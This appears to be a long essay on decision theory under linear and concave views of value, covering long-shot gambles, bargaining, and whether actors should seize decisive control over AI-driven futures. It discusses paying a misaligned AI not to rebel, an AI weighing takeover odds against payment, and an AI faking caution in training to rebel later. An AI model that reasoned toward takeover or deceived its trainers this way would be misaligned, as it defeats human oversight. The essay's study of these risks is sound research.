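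For a stranger's promise or a new law of physics, *a* might well be above 1, but it probably isn't for space settlement. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, a civilisation that can send a probe to one distant galaxy needs few extra resources to send probes to millions more. The chance of reaching a billion galaxies is therefore much greater than a billionth of the chance of reaching one.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this kind of suspicion may explain some of our dislike of reckless choices. When stakes are very high, people start to wonder whether their evidence is reliable or whether somebody is tricking them. If such doubts had no place, the reckless choice might be reasonable. If so, the reply makes real disagreements rare, because few plans that promise vast futures deserve even a 0.001% chance of success, but it doesn't remove the disagreement about a plan that does.

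### Long shots that point in opposite directions

A plan with a tiny chance of filling the galaxies with happiness probably also has a tiny chance of filling them with misery. An AI system powerful enough to build a near-best future could build a terrible one if its goals were slightly wrong. Every such plan may also have a rival whose supporters say the first plan would ruin everything. Perhaps these possibilities cancel out, in which case the choice would depend on ordinary considerations.

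On a linear view, the chances of a vast good future and a vast bad one would have to cancel almost perfectly before the safe option became better. Suppose the plan has a 0.0010% chance of a future worth 1 and a 0.0009% chance of one worth −1. Its expected value is one millionth, which is still 10^16 times the value of common-sense utopia. For the safe option to be better, the two chances would have to match to about one part in 10^17. The match must be even closer under Wilkinson's repaired rule for futures without a limit, where a perfectly symmetrical future has a value of zero but the slightest tilt towards good or bad outweighs any finite benefit.

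The possibility of misery can just as easily reverse the advice. If the chance of the terrible future is 0.0011%, the plan is worse than extinction on the linear view, and people with linear and concave views should all refuse it. Since nobody can estimate such chances to within a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, a person with a linear view has strong reason to investigate further before acting, but not to ignore long shots. This reply changes which plan they should favour and often brings them into agreement with everyone else for the time being, but the disagreement returns once they have good evidence that the balance is positive.

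### Safer routes to the same prize

This choice, like the gamble on a utopia twenty times the size, depends partly on whether the safe society could grow later. If common-sense utopia had a one-in-100,000 chance of growing safely into a near-best future, it would offer the same chance of the vast outcome as the gamble, without the risk of extinction, so people with linear and concave views should both choose safety. A free society surely has a better chance than that, unless something prevents it from growing.

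The same comparison applies today, when no good future is guaranteed. Suppose a government can spend its money on tests that cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and that survivors have a 10% chance of reaching a near-best future. The tests then raise the chance of a near-best future by 0.01 percentage points, which is ten times the gamble's total chance of success, and they put nothing else at risk. If the survivors' chance were only 1%, the tests would still match the gamble.

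This is the strongest of the four replies, partly because it also works when the future's possible value may have no limit. If positronium computers or baby universes are possible, a civilisation that survives will have millions of years to discover them. Someone who cares mainly about such possibilities should usually want to protect that civilisation, since the physics will be the same later. A long shot makes sense for them only if it offers something their successors couldn't get for themselves.

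Sometimes, however, no safer route is left. A person may have no way to reduce ordinary risks further, or the safe future may really be closed to growth, as in the story of the permanent ban. Someone with a linear view and someone who puts a low ceiling on the future's value would then disagree about what the engineers should do, and learning more about the safe path would not settle their disagreement. But the engineers would have to be very sure that the ban is permanent. If campaigning for a review of the treaty had even a one-in-50,000 chance of safely leading to a near-best future, it would be twice as good as the launch on a linear view.

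## Would a linear view favour seizing decisive control over sharing it?

Governments and AI companies already compete for a lead in advanced AI, and one of them might eventually have to choose between sharing power over the future and trying to take all of it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world completely. He thought such a lead was most likely if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, because the leading project could then finish before the next one started. If the same progress took decades, rivals would have time to catch up.

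The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the lead needed to seize control depends on the circumstances. A technology that would have let someone conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since a ruler must be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. An actor might therefore be able to start a catastrophic war long before it could be sure of winning one, so most attempts to seize control would be gambles.

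Bostrom also considered why people with a decisive advantage might not use it. His reasons include uncertainty, the drawbacks of a takeover, and bounded utility functions, which make a secure portion of the world nearly as attractive as the whole.

### Half for certain or a try for most

Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that AI could reduce conflict by making everyone much richer. In his model, two parties each start with half of all resources. The total then grows a thousandfold, and a party can accept half of it or try to take 90%. Drexler uses logarithmic utility, on which every doubling of resources adds the same value. Accepting half multiplies a party's resources by 1,000, which is about ten doublings. Taking 90% multiplies them by 1,800, which is less than one additional doubling.

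Drexler gives no break-even probability, but we can work one out if we assume that a failed attempt leaves a party with its starting holdings. If the original total is 1, sharing gives each party 500, success gives 900 and failure leaves 0.5. The break-even probabilities are:

- Linear: (500 − 0.5) / (900 − 0.5) ≈ 56%
- Logarithmic: ln(1,000) / ln(1,800) ≈ 92%

A party with a 75% chance of success should therefore try for 90% if its view is linear, but share if its view is logarithmic. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of growth. In the last row, the total grows from one star system to all 10^22 accessible ones.

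| Total resources multiply by | Linear | Square root | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 29% | 35% | 41% |
| 10 | 53% | 67% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 74% | 92% |
| 10^22 | 56% | 75% | 99% |

Growth makes even a linear party more willing to share, because it would lose its half of the gains if an attempt to seize control failed. But its break-even probability of success never rises above 5/9, or about 56%. The limit is about 75% under the square root, while under the logarithm the probability keeps rising towards 100%.

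Drexler's argument also requires people to foresee the whole expansion and make a single decision about it, and he warns that a series of small decisions is different. Seventeen rounds of 50% growth multiply resources by about 1,000, but a logarithmic party that looked only one round ahead would face the 41% in the table's first row each time. He also accepts that growth does less to satisfy people who want status or power over others. For example, someone who mainly wants to be richer than a rival gains nothing when both become a thousand times richer.

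The assumption about failure matters much more on the logarithmic view. If a failed attempt left a party with only a millionth of its starting holdings, its break-even probability would rise from 92% to 97%. If failure left it with nothing, the party would need to be certain of success, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The linear break-even probability would hardly change in either case.

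When success brings everything and failure brings nothing, a linear party has a selfish reason to try for control only if its chance of winning is greater than the share it could get peacefully. Suppose two rivals could split the world evenly, and each has an even chance of winning a fight. Neither would gain on average by fighting, and any damage would make them worse off. A selfish party with a decisive advantage would usually try for control whether its view was linear or logarithmic, because its chance of success would be close to 100%.

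### When a rival's share has value too

Drexler's parties want resources for themselves. An impartial actor cares about how well people use resources, whoever owns them, so it counts a rival's share for something. Set the value of complete control to 1. Let *s* be the share the actor would keep by agreement, *r* how well the rival would use its resources compared with the actor, and *f* the value of the future if the attempt fails. On a linear view, sharing is worth

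s + (1 − s) × r

and an attempt with a probability of success *p* is worth p + (1 − p) × f. The attempt is worth making when

p > (s + (1 − s)r − f) / (1 − f)

Suppose an alliance of democracies could keep half of accessible resources by agreement, and believes its rival would use the other half 60% as well as the alliance would. On a linear view, sharing is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If a failed attempt to seize control would leave the rival in charge of a damaged civilisation worth 0.5, the alliance needs a chance of success above (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 60%. The table shows how this threshold changes if failure does more or less damage, and adds two views on which value is concave in the total amount of well-used resources.

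| View | Rival takes over, no damage (f = 0.6) | Rival takes over, some damage (f = 0.5) | Extinction (f = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Square root | 53% | 64% | 89% |
| Bounded, r/(r + 0.01) | 62% | 75% | 99.8% |

The linear figure in the first column equals the alliance's share, 50%, and it would be the same whether the rival used resources 90% as well or not well at all. A rival that uses resources better makes sharing more attractive but also makes losing less bad, and on a linear view these effects cancel exactly. An impartial actor with this view needs better odds than a selfish one only when the attempt could do damage.

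The concave views also differ less from the linear view for an impartial actor than for a selfish one. A party that cared only about its own holdings, and would be left with nothing if it failed, would need a 71% chance of success to favour seizing control under the square root view and 99% under the bounded view. The impartial thresholds in the first column are 53% and 62%. An impartial actor counts the rival's resources as part of a good future, so even losing leaves a large total, and extra resources matter less. Whether concave values would lead leaders to share power therefore depends partly on whether those values are concave in the leaders' own resources or in everyone's.

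The alliance might also be wrong about what is good. Suppose it is 70% confident in its own values, gives the rival's values the other 30%, and thinks resources used on the wrong values are worthless. On a linear view, complete control then has an expected value of 0.7 and an equal split has 0.5. If a failed attempt at control meant extinction, the alliance would need about a 71% chance of success to justify trying. If its confidence fell to 50%, complete control would be no better than sharing, so the alliance would have no reason to risk anything for it. If value is instead the square root of resources, an equal split is worth about 0.71, because somebody with the right values is guaranteed half of the resources. Complete control is worth slightly less, at 0.70, so the alliance should refuse it even if taking it carried no risk.

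A sole ruler with superintelligent advisers could think more carefully than anyone has before, but might still not correct their own mistakes. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Forethought suspects that most people would reject conclusions very different from their present views. The paper also reports that a surprising number of readers of its drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of finding out what is best and bringing it about.

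Sharing is harder to defend if the best uses of resources are far better than almost all others and hardly anyone shares the actor's values, because both *s* and *r* may then be close to zero. On a linear view, an actor that would get 1% of resources by agreement, and sees no value in the rest, should try for everything if its chance of success is above 1%, provided failure is no worse than extinction. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, the chance of success must be above 10%.

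Forethought considers whether this means people should seek personal power, and mostly rejects the idea. Suppose someone with a billionth of the world's power increases it a hundredfold. If nobody else will ever share their values, this might raise the value of the future to one millionth of what it would be if they ruled everything. But if careful reflection leads many people to the same values, and a future in which we survive would achieve 10% of what is possible, then raising the chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth just as much. Forethought thinks a person who devoted their life to raising that chance could raise it by more.

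The comparison is persuasive for nearly everyone, but it depends on starting with almost no power. The head of a leading AI project might go from 1% of the world's power to most of it, a gain far larger than any likely improvement in the odds of survival. Such a person needs other reasons to hold back, such as doubt about their own values and the fact that others can reason the same way. If a hundred groups each expect a 1% share and each thinks its chance of winning is slightly higher, all of them will fight, even though most of them must be wrong about their chances.

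### What an attempt can cost

The 60% threshold leaves out risks such as a war that ends in extinction. Suppose the alliance has a 70% chance of success, so the attempt is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, compared with 0.8 for sharing. A 6% chance of such a war would reduce the attempt's value to just below 0.8. Nuclear retaliation is an obvious way for this to happen, because a state that is losing its ability to defend itself may strike while it still can. A rival could strike even earlier if it noticed the preparations.

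The alliance's leaders might also succeed and then abuse their power or fight each other over it. If this made their rule 8% less valuable than they had expected, the attempt would be worth 0.794 and sharing would again be better. Leaders without rivals can keep making the same mistake for a very long time. Forethought adds that when few people hold power, the right moral view is less likely to have any supporters among them.

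A race for control can cause a disaster even if nobody attacks anyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

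Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s* × (1 − *e*). Overtaking is better whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the most safety the leader can afford is

s = Δ / e

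or full safety, if this comes to more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the leader's level of safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If each team thinks the other's success would be half as good as its own, *e* is 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. When *e* is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

For an impartial team, 1 − *e* equals *r*, the relative value of the rival's use of resources, so a linear view makes the race dangerous only if the teams also think badly of each other's plans. For selfish teams, concave values make the race safer only if the loser keeps something. If the winner would leave the loser a tenth of resources, *e* is 0.9 on a linear view and 0.68 under the square root. With the same lead, the chance of disaster is then 67% on the linear view and 56% under the square root. If the loser gets nothing, *e* is 1 on both views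 and the race is equally dangerous.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that extra teams can increase the danger, and so can better information about each team's capability. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to cut safety in order to win.

On a linear view, extinction, a careless AI launch and permanent misrule matter far more than war deaths or broken promises, because each reduces what the whole future will contain. War deaths and broken promises matter mainly through their lasting effects. Common-sense utopia, with a hundred billion people alive at any time, is worth only about 10^-22 of the best feasible future, so a war that killed a billion people but left civilisation able to recover completely would lose less than that. A concave view doesn't necessarily give these deaths much more weight, because a billion lives are also a small part of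 a utopia that lasts for billions of years. A person-affecting view does give them much more weight, and so does a moral rule against killing people to gain power, which someone with a linear view can also accept.

Lost trust matters more to a linear view than it might seem. After a failed attempt, the rival may refuse to cooperate on AI safety, offer a smaller share or reject any agreement. Each of these lowers *f*, which raises the chance of success an actor needs to justify trying.

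### Nearby galaxies and distant ones

The alliance and its rival divided everything in half, but people who value resources differently can often do better than an even split. Forethought imagines a society where most people would be content with common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy. The majority gets nearly everything it wants, and the utilitarians give up one part in 20 billion, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. To do better by force, the utilitarians would need a chance of failure below one in 20 billion. A linear view therefore gives strong reason to bargain with people who are easy to satisfy.

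The parties can also divide up risks. Even a very advanced civilisation might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A linear party loses nothing on average by giving up secure galaxies for a large enough number of doubtful ones, while a concave party would rather have the secure ones.

A comment on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggests a bet on the size of the universe. The less concave party would take more of the resources if there turn out to be many and give up its share if there are few. Suppose a linear party and a logarithmic one both think there is an equal chance that they can reach 1 unit of resources or 100.

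| Agreement | If 1 unit is within reach | If 100 units are within reach | Linear party's average | Guaranteed amount the logarithmic party would find equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.5 each | 50 each | 25.25 | 5 |
| Bet | All to the logarithmic party | 70 to the linear party, 30 to the logarithmic one | 35 | 5.5 |

Both prefer the bet. The linear party gets nothing in the small universe, but it never stood to gain much there.

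People can also bargain over timing. Those who care most about people alive today may want resources soon, while others may not mind waiting a million years for a larger amount. The date of the agreement matters too, because people's values can become less concave as they get richer. Many people have selfish wants that take fairly few resources to satisfy, plus a weaker moral or personal aim that could absorb any amount. If they bargain while still fairly poor, they may be happy with goods that use few resources on a cosmic scale. Once they have those goods, only the unlimited aim is left, and Forethought warns that a small amount of resources can't satisfy it.

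### Why bargains fail

The bet on the size of the universe works only if the loser pays. According to another comment on *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, the losing side may have no reason to keep its promise once the result is known. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI might help by making contracts that nobody can break. But a party that later gains a decisive advantage could ignore any contract that depends on its rivals to enforce it. So the parties would have to agree on limits to each other's power, and set up ways to enforce them, before any of them gains such an advantage.

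Deals are also harder when both parties have linear views and want different things from the same resources. Forethought describes two people who both care about worship but follow different gods. They have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, even though their views look more alike. Sometimes a mixed use can satisfy both sides, as when people who value only happiness and people who value mainly wisdom create a society that is both very happy and very wise. But if each side's ideal use of a galaxy is extremely specific, a mixture may be worth little more to either side than having half the galaxy to use as it likes.

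Even without such mixtures, avoiding a fight leaves more to divide. Suppose one party has a 60% chance of winning, the winner takes everything and the fighting destroys 20% of all resources. On a linear view, fighting is worth 48% of the original resources to the stronger party and 32% to the weaker one, so both prefer any agreement that gives the stronger party between 48% and 68%. If both value resources by their square root, the range widens to between about 29% and 87%.

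The wider range is useful because people tend to overestimate their chances. If the first party thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and the second thinks it has a 60% chance, linear parties will demand at least 56% and 48%, which add up to 104%. They will fight unless one of them changes its mind. Square-root parties with the same beliefs could still make a deal, because they would settle for about 39% and 29%. This seems to me a better reason to worry about linear views than the selfish break-even probabilities, since both sides would prefer an agreement if their beliefs were accurate.

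Threats are a more disturbing problem. In one of Forethought's examples, a person who doesn't care about animals threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Whether or not the victim gives in, they end up worse off than if the other person had never been there. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they have to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

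If people carry out threats, the losses can be large on many views. Suppose 5% of resources go to making others miserable, and each unit used this way does ten times as much harm as a well-used unit does good. On a linear view, the future is then worth 0.95 − 0.5, or 0.45. If the figure is 10%, the future is worse than extinction. The losses can be even greater on some bounded views, especially those that limit how good things can get but not how bad, where extra happiness elsewhere can't make up for the misery.

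A defender of seizing control could argue that a sole ruler would end threats. Forethought admits it isn't obvious whether groups with different values could agree on a stable legal system that prevents threats. But an attempt to take over gives everyone else a reason to make threats right away, and a ruler with bad values could cause the same misery without threatening anybody. Agreements can also lose value without any threats. If the world decides by majority vote, for example, the majority might ban things it has no particular use for but that a minority values enormously.

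How much a party with linear aims gains from bargaining depends heavily on how many others have linear aims. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in a thousand has altruistic aims, altruists will be about one in a hundred of those with roughly linear aims of any kind. The others might want endless copies of themselves or more galaxies than anyone else, and they would compete directly with the altruists for whatever the easily satisfied majority left over.

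### Paying an AI not to rebel

A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could face the same choice between a secure share and an attempt at control. In 2026, Forethought proposed training AI systems so that the more resources they have, the less they value extra ones. People could then pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. Forethought presents this as a backup in case training an AI to have good goals fails. It thinks a similar attitude to resources is probably a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world.

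Imagine an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If its view of resources is linear, only an offer of more than half the universe will stop it from trying. Such an offer would be ruinously expensive, and the AI would probably not believe it. Forethought instead recommends training AIs to act roughly according to the utility function

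u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility can never rise above 1, so a successful takeover is worth at most 1 and a 50% chance of it at most 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it *x* dollars. It will cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is roughly 10 cents a day. If the AI were 90% sure of getting paid, $82 would be enough.

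A small payment could be enough mainly because there is a ceiling on how much the AI values resources. An AI that valued resources by their square root, which has no ceiling, would want more than a quarter of the universe even if it trusted the offer completely. The ceiling could be higher than in Forethought's main example, though. If the curve levelled off 10,000 times more slowly, the payment needed would be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might be affordable if the AI could do extremely valuable work.

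A low price also lets people pay an AI for more than obedience. Suppose people want the AI to solve a safety research problem, and the solution would lower the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. An AI with a linear view would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while Forethought's example AI would want $1.99. People could also pay an AI to reveal that its goals are wrong, and then study it.

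Too much caution would also cause problems. An AI whose utility levelled off even sooner than that of Forethought's example AI might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than work for a 51% chance of $394. The example AI would choose to work.

Its preferences are strange by human standards, since it would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the entire universe. Forethought argues that an intelligent system need not reason its way out of them, because they are consistent and nobody could exploit them with a series of bad trades. An AI with this utility function that would refuse each of several independent gambles would also refuse the whole set, whereas many cautious people would refuse one favourable gamble but accept a hundred of them, because the wins and losses tend to average out.

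Cooperation might not be the safe choice for such an AI. A comment on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggests that a concave AI might kill all humans now because leaving them alive is less predictable. Forethought considers related worries and argues that the AI would still cooperate if it thought payment was more likely than a successful rebellion, since it could use the money to advance its goals a little whatever else happened. Forethought concedes a problem with instructions that greatly increase a very small risk of catastrophe. An AI that was 90% sure it could still receive and spend its pay after a catastrophe would tolerate roughly a tenfold increase in the risk, but some useful instructions might increase it a thousandfold.

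The AI also has to believe the offer. Its developers control almost everything it sees and may often test it with fake promises, so it would have good reason to doubt them. Forethought proposes paying AIs real money from the start, building a public record of those payments and reserving some communication channels for honest offers. Keeping the sums small helps, because the AI would know that its developers could easily afford them. Small sums also make it hard for outsiders to bribe the AI. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developers will pay it $394, and no more than a 50% chance that an outsider will pay it anything, the outsider can't win it over even by offering the universe.

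A more basic difficulty is that developers can train an AI on small gambles but can't safely train it on real opportunities to take over the world. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested one way to make risk aversion carry over to new situations. They wrote descriptions of a cautious character, including its utility function, and trained four fairly small language models to act as if they were always given the description. The training didn't include the kind of multiple-choice gamble used in the main test.

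The researchers then changed the format of the decisions, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". Across four such changes, the best versions of two of the models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on gambles. For the other two models, direct training did as well or better. As side effects, all four models became more inclined towards immediate rewards, and the largest was too cautious on every question testing whether it had learned the right degree of caution. Dhoot and colleagues also describe earlier work in which training on low stakes carried over only partially to astronomical ones.

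Existing commercial models are far less cautious than Forethought's purposes require. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value various models would give up to avoid risk. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT 5.6 Sol went from nothing at $10 to about 8%. Forethought's example AI would give up nearly everything at that scale, since it would swap a 50% chance of $20 million for about $70. It is mildly encouraging that the models were more cautious at higher stakes, but the researchers don't know why they were. The models may be copying a human pattern from their training data.

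An ambitious AI might also pretend to be cautious during training and rebel later. Forethought thinks an AI is less likely to fake its attitude to resources than to fake more complicated goals, because it may learn a simple attitude to resources before it becomes able to deceive anyone. Forethought acknowledges that this is a guess about how training will go.

Payment cannot persuade an AI to cooperate if it is more confident of taking over than of being paid. For example, no sum would be enough for an AI that puts its chance of taking over at 99.9% and its chance of being paid at 99%. Forethought would therefore pay earlier systems that are less sure they could take over to help make their more powerful successors safe.

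## Are concave views reliably cautious at this scale?

An AI trained on Forethought's plan would value only its own wealth, and a few hundred dollars would give it nearly all the value it could get from money. Moral views, however, are usually about the whole world. If value levels off as the total amount of good in the universe grows, someone with a concave view may be much more willing to take risks than the break-even figures so far suggest, because humanity controls only part of that total.

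### Value beyond our reach

According to leading cosmological theories, the universe is far larger than the part we can observe and could even be infinite. Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that it very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations. Let *B* be the amount of resources that those civilisations use well, measured as a multiple of everything accessible to us. If humanity adds a share *r*, the gain in value is

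V(B + r) − V(B)

A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, and when *B* is large, everything humanity could ever do covers only a short stretch of the curve. The table gives the break-even probability for choosing between a guaranteed tenth of accessible resources and a chance of getting all of them.

| Well-used resources elsewhere (*B*) | Linear | Square root | Bounded, r/(r + 0.01) |
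|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 32% | 92% |
| 1 | 10% | 12% | 18% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

If one other civilisation is as successful as ours could be, the bounded figure falls from 92% to 18%. The change is even larger with a lower ceiling. For example, the low-ceiling view from the devil's story values *r* star systems at r/(r + 0.25). If about 100,000 star systems elsewhere were already full of happy people, someone with this view would consider a 0.001% chance of everything to be as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

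Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that many other views change in the same way. Average utilitarianism, for example, measures a population by its average wellbeing, so in an otherwise empty universe it gives no reason to create more people who are just as happy as the first. Now suppose *n* people live elsewhere with average wellbeing *a*. Adding *m* people with wellbeing *w* changes the average by

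m × (w − a) / (n + m)

While *m* is small compared with *n*, doubling the number of extra people almost doubles the difference they make. An average utilitarian should then act like someone who adds up how far each new person's welfare is above a fixed level. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real populations beyond our influence may be large enough for this to matter in practice.

For a view with a ceiling, however, the break-even probability depends heavily on how sure we are that the others exist. Suppose there is a 99% chance that *B* is 10 and a 1% chance that we are alone. The bounded break-even probability is then 91%, close to the figure for an empty universe. In a crowded universe, total value is already near the ceiling and we can barely change it, so almost everything at stake depends on the 1% chance that we are alone. Even if that chance were one in 10,000, the break-even probability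 would be 53%. With a 1% chance of being alone, the square root, which has no ceiling, gives about 12%. Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that we can treat whole-universe bounded views as linear "for all practical purposes" therefore seems too strong unless we are almost certain that we are not alone.

Uncertainty about the rest of the universe can also favour bold choices. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that when people are uncertain enough about the rest of the universe, ruling out dominated options can support most of the plausible advice of the expected value rule.

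Compare a sure gain of 1 with an even chance of 3 or nothing. Neither dominates the other. Now add an independent background amount that is as likely to be above its middle value as below it. Suppose it differs from that value by 10 on average, and that larger differences are exponentially less likely. Setting the middle value at zero, the chances of reaching various totals are:

| Total | With the sure gain | With the gamble |
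|---|---|---|
| Above −10 | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Above 1 | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| Above 10 | 20.3% | 21.6% |

The gamble is ahead at every other total too, so anyone who prefers a higher total should take it, whatever the shape of their value curve. This result requires the background to vary smoothly and widely compared with the stakes, so it doesn't apply to the example where *B* is either 10 or nothing. A bet on every accessible galaxy would need background uncertainty on at least that scale.

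### Counting only our own contribution

A person can avoid all this by capping the value they place on the difference humanity makes and ignoring everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to caring about what happens inside one bubble in the ocean, however many other bubbles there are. If the cap is low enough, the person stays cautious whatever exists elsewhere.

The drawback is that they may choose a stochastically dominated option. Suppose an unknown fact of physics is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, a distant region has no happy worlds and our bold plan would create 21. If it is false, the region has ten happy worlds and the bold plan would cause our extinction. A safe plan would create ten happy worlds either way.

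| | Fact is true | Fact is false |
|---|---|---|
| Happy worlds elsewhere | 0 | 10 |
| Total with the safe plan | 10 | 20 |
| Total with the bold plan | 21 | 10 |

Both plans have a 50% chance of producing a universe with ten happy worlds. Otherwise, the bold plan gives 21 and the safe plan gives 20, so the bold plan dominates for the universe as a whole. But someone who values only humanity's contribution, by its square root, would choose the safe plan. Under that plan humanity contributes ten worlds for certain, for a value of √10, or about 3.2. Under the bold plan it has an even chance of contributing 21 worlds or none, for an expected value of half of √21, or about 2.3.

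*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) holds that true benevolence is a desire for the world to be better, and that some common ways of wanting to make a difference conflict with it. Someone could reply that we have a special responsibility for our own civilisation, as parents do for their children. That is reasonable, but it gives up the impartiality that leads many people to care about distant galaxies.

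The essay *Better difference-making views* considers some repairs. One is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. In the example, this would match 10 with 10 and 21 with 20, and the bold plan would win. Another is to stop using inaction as the baseline for every difference. Views of the second kind could support risky bets even more than a risk-neutral view does.

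### A ceiling without a floor

People who hold bounded views also have to decide how bad a future can get. Forethought argues that there is no lower limit, giving the example of a future in which all the solar system's resources support beings in excruciating pain. Making that future ten times larger seems to make it about ten times as bad, even if making a utopia ten times larger wouldn't make it ten times as good. If there were a lower limit, more misery would hardly matter once a world was bad enough. Someone in such a world might then accept a gamble with an even chance of making it vastly worse and an even chance of adding enough happiness to offset the existing misery.

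Without a floor, however, tiny chances of vast suffering outweigh everything else. Suppose common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, nothing can be worth more than 1, and each star system full of misery is worth −0.8. If all 10^22 accessible systems were miserable, the future would be worth −8 × 10^21. If the chance of this is just above one in 10^22, survival is worse than extinction in expectation, even if every other possible future is worth 1.

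A person with this view should favour some extreme gambles, such as a plan that raises the risk of extinction by ten percentage points but cuts the chance of universal misery by one in 10^20. The plan's expected loss is at most 0.1, and its expected gain is 80. People often adopt a ceiling to avoid fanaticism about tiny chances of enormous goods, but without a floor they face the same problem with tiny chances of enormous harms. On a linear view that treats happiness and misery alike, survival is worthwhile as long as the good futures outweigh the bad ones on average.

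Most large futures would contain both happiness and misery, and there are two ways to combine them. The joint method subtracts the misery from the happiness and then applies the curve. The separate method applies the curve to each and then subtracts. With the curve r/(r + 0.25) for both, the two methods disagree about a simple choice:

| Future | Joint method | Separate method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of good and 1 of bad | 0.97 | 0.18 |
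| 5 units of good and none of bad | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Under the separate method, a small amount of misery can remove most of a large future's value. If people settled all 10^22 star systems and just one was miserable, the future would be worth 0.2, a quarter of the value of common-sense utopia. The joint method avoids this but also has strange results. A million galaxies of happiness and a million of equal misery would cancel out, and adding one common-sense utopia would raise the total from 0 to 0.8. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the separate method without a floor may be the least implausible kind of bounded view. They also think the joint method makes a great future easy to achieve, but may favour extinction if it has no floor.

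### Does risk aversion favour extinction?

The risk-averse decision rule that Pettigrew studies can also favour extinction, even when happiness and misery count linearly. He measures a future's value by the number of extremely happy life-years it contains, or the equivalent.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 0.000015% |
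| Extinct within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Middling | 10^11 | About 99% | 98.5% |
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0000032% |

We calculate a future's weight by raising the chance of doing at least that well to the power 1.5, then subtracting the chance of doing better, raised to the same power. At this moderate level of risk aversion, an even chance of 100 units or nothing is worth about as much as 35 units for certain.

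Pettigrew compares two charities, one that raises the chance of a painless extinction by one in 100,000 and one that lowers it by the same amount. The expected value rule favours the second, which adds about a billion happy life-years on average. The risk-averse rule ranks the first charity above doing nothing, and doing nothing above the second, because it gives the long miserable future nearly five times as much weight as the long happy one, even though the happy one is a hundred times as likely.

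A concave curve alone doesn't have this effect. If we kept the expected value rule and valued both happiness and misery by their square roots, the long happy future would still count for a hundred times as much as the miserable one. Pettigrew's ranking also depends on the chance of the miserable future. It reverses if that chance is below about one in 24 million with the power at 1.5, or about one in 100 million with the power at 2. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these probabilities from his one in 10 million.

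Pettigrew then argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously for others. He imagines eight climbers roped together on a dangerous mountain, three of whom would rather turn back, with a leader who can't consult any of them. He thinks she should turn back, because we should give extra weight to the more cautious people whom our choices might harm. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too. In the published version, Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-term future is among our most urgent priorities, rather than as a case for hastening extinction.

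*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) explains the climbing case differently. The leader may have a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but promising procedure on a patient who agrees to it, without first finding out how the patient feels about risk in general.

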